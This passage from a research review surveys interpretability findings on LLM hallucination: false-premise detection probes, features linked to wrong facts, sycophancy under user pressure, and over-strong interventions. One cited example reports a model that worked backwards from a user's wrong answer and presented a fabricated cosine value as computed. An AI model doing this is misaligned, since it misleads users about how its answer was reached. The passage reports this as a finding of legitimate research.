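*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared several possible warning signs for false premises in five open models, using two sets of questions. The first set contrasts answerable questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. The second contains questions from Reddit users, some with a false premise and some without. The table shows AUROCs.

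| Signal | Unanswerable questions | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words in the question, without any model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

The near-perfect scores for unanswerable questions are misleading, because a program that used only the questions' wording did almost as well. On the Reddit questions, which are a fairer test, the model's internal activity contained a moderate sign that the premise was false, but this sign barely affected the model's confidence in its answer.

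When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about nonexistent countries, the model's answer confidence alone distinguished them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. Familiarity may explain why an invented name can lower a model's confidence when a false claim about familiar things often doesn't, but this test covered only one small model.

On the internal measure of answerability, questions that the models answered wrongly scored much like those they answered correctly, so a warning based on this measure would miss many ordinary gaps in knowledge.

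The internal signal may still be useful. Telling a model to check premises made it dispute sound questions as well as faulty ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving that instruction only when the probe flagged a question tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

### Exact facts, pressure and altered puzzles

There is little evidence about prompts that ask for exact facts. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that some features accompany wrong numbers and others accompany replies that substitute one person or thing for another. If so, these errors may arise in partly different ways. But the features are tied to the error in the reply, so they don't show that asking for a number makes an error more likely. To test that, researchers would need to compare the model's internal activity when they ask for an exact answer and when they ask for an approximate answer to the same question.

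The Transformer Circuits Thread article gives a clear example of the effect of pressure from a user. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model can't work out this cosine directly. It worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features involved moved the model away from 0.8.

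When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, different suggestions from the user didn't change its final answer. This is consistent with the idea that users sway a model more easily when it doesn't know the answer. The researchers couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because their method doesn't trace how the model directs attention to parts of the prompt.

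None of these experiments measured a model's internal activity while it answered an altered riddle. The closest are the experiments with altered titles, where changing "Yellow" to "Turquoise" activated the unknown-name feature. A riddle in which the boy's father is the surgeon contains no unfamiliar name, so a familiarity signal does not detect the change.

Over-compliance doesn't explain errors on altered riddles well either, because a model that followed the riddle's text more closely would get it right. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, strengthening the neurons made models more likely to follow a passage containing false claims about Marie Curie. Under the definition in *HalluLens*, following a supplied passage is the faithful response. Knowledge overshadowing is a better candidate, but Zhang and colleagues measured it through changes in answer probabilities, which don't show where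 in the model the familiar answer overrides the correct one.

### Interventions that change too much

An intervention can affect a reply simply by disrupting the model. Ferrando and colleagues added patterns about twice as large as the model's normal activity in the relevant layers. Itai and colleagues found that changing early layers often made the text break down, for example into repeated words, and left those layers out. Comparing the results with those from random features or directions helps, because general disruption should appear in both, but it doesn't rule out side effects specific to the chosen feature. Researchers found one such effect, reduced attention to names in Gemma, only because they looked for it.

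Except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the models in these studies are open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. The Claude results come from a handful of prompts that the researchers chose because their method worked on them. They report many other cases where the method gave no satisfactory explanation, so the Karpathy example shows one way a model can invent a reference, but not how common it is.
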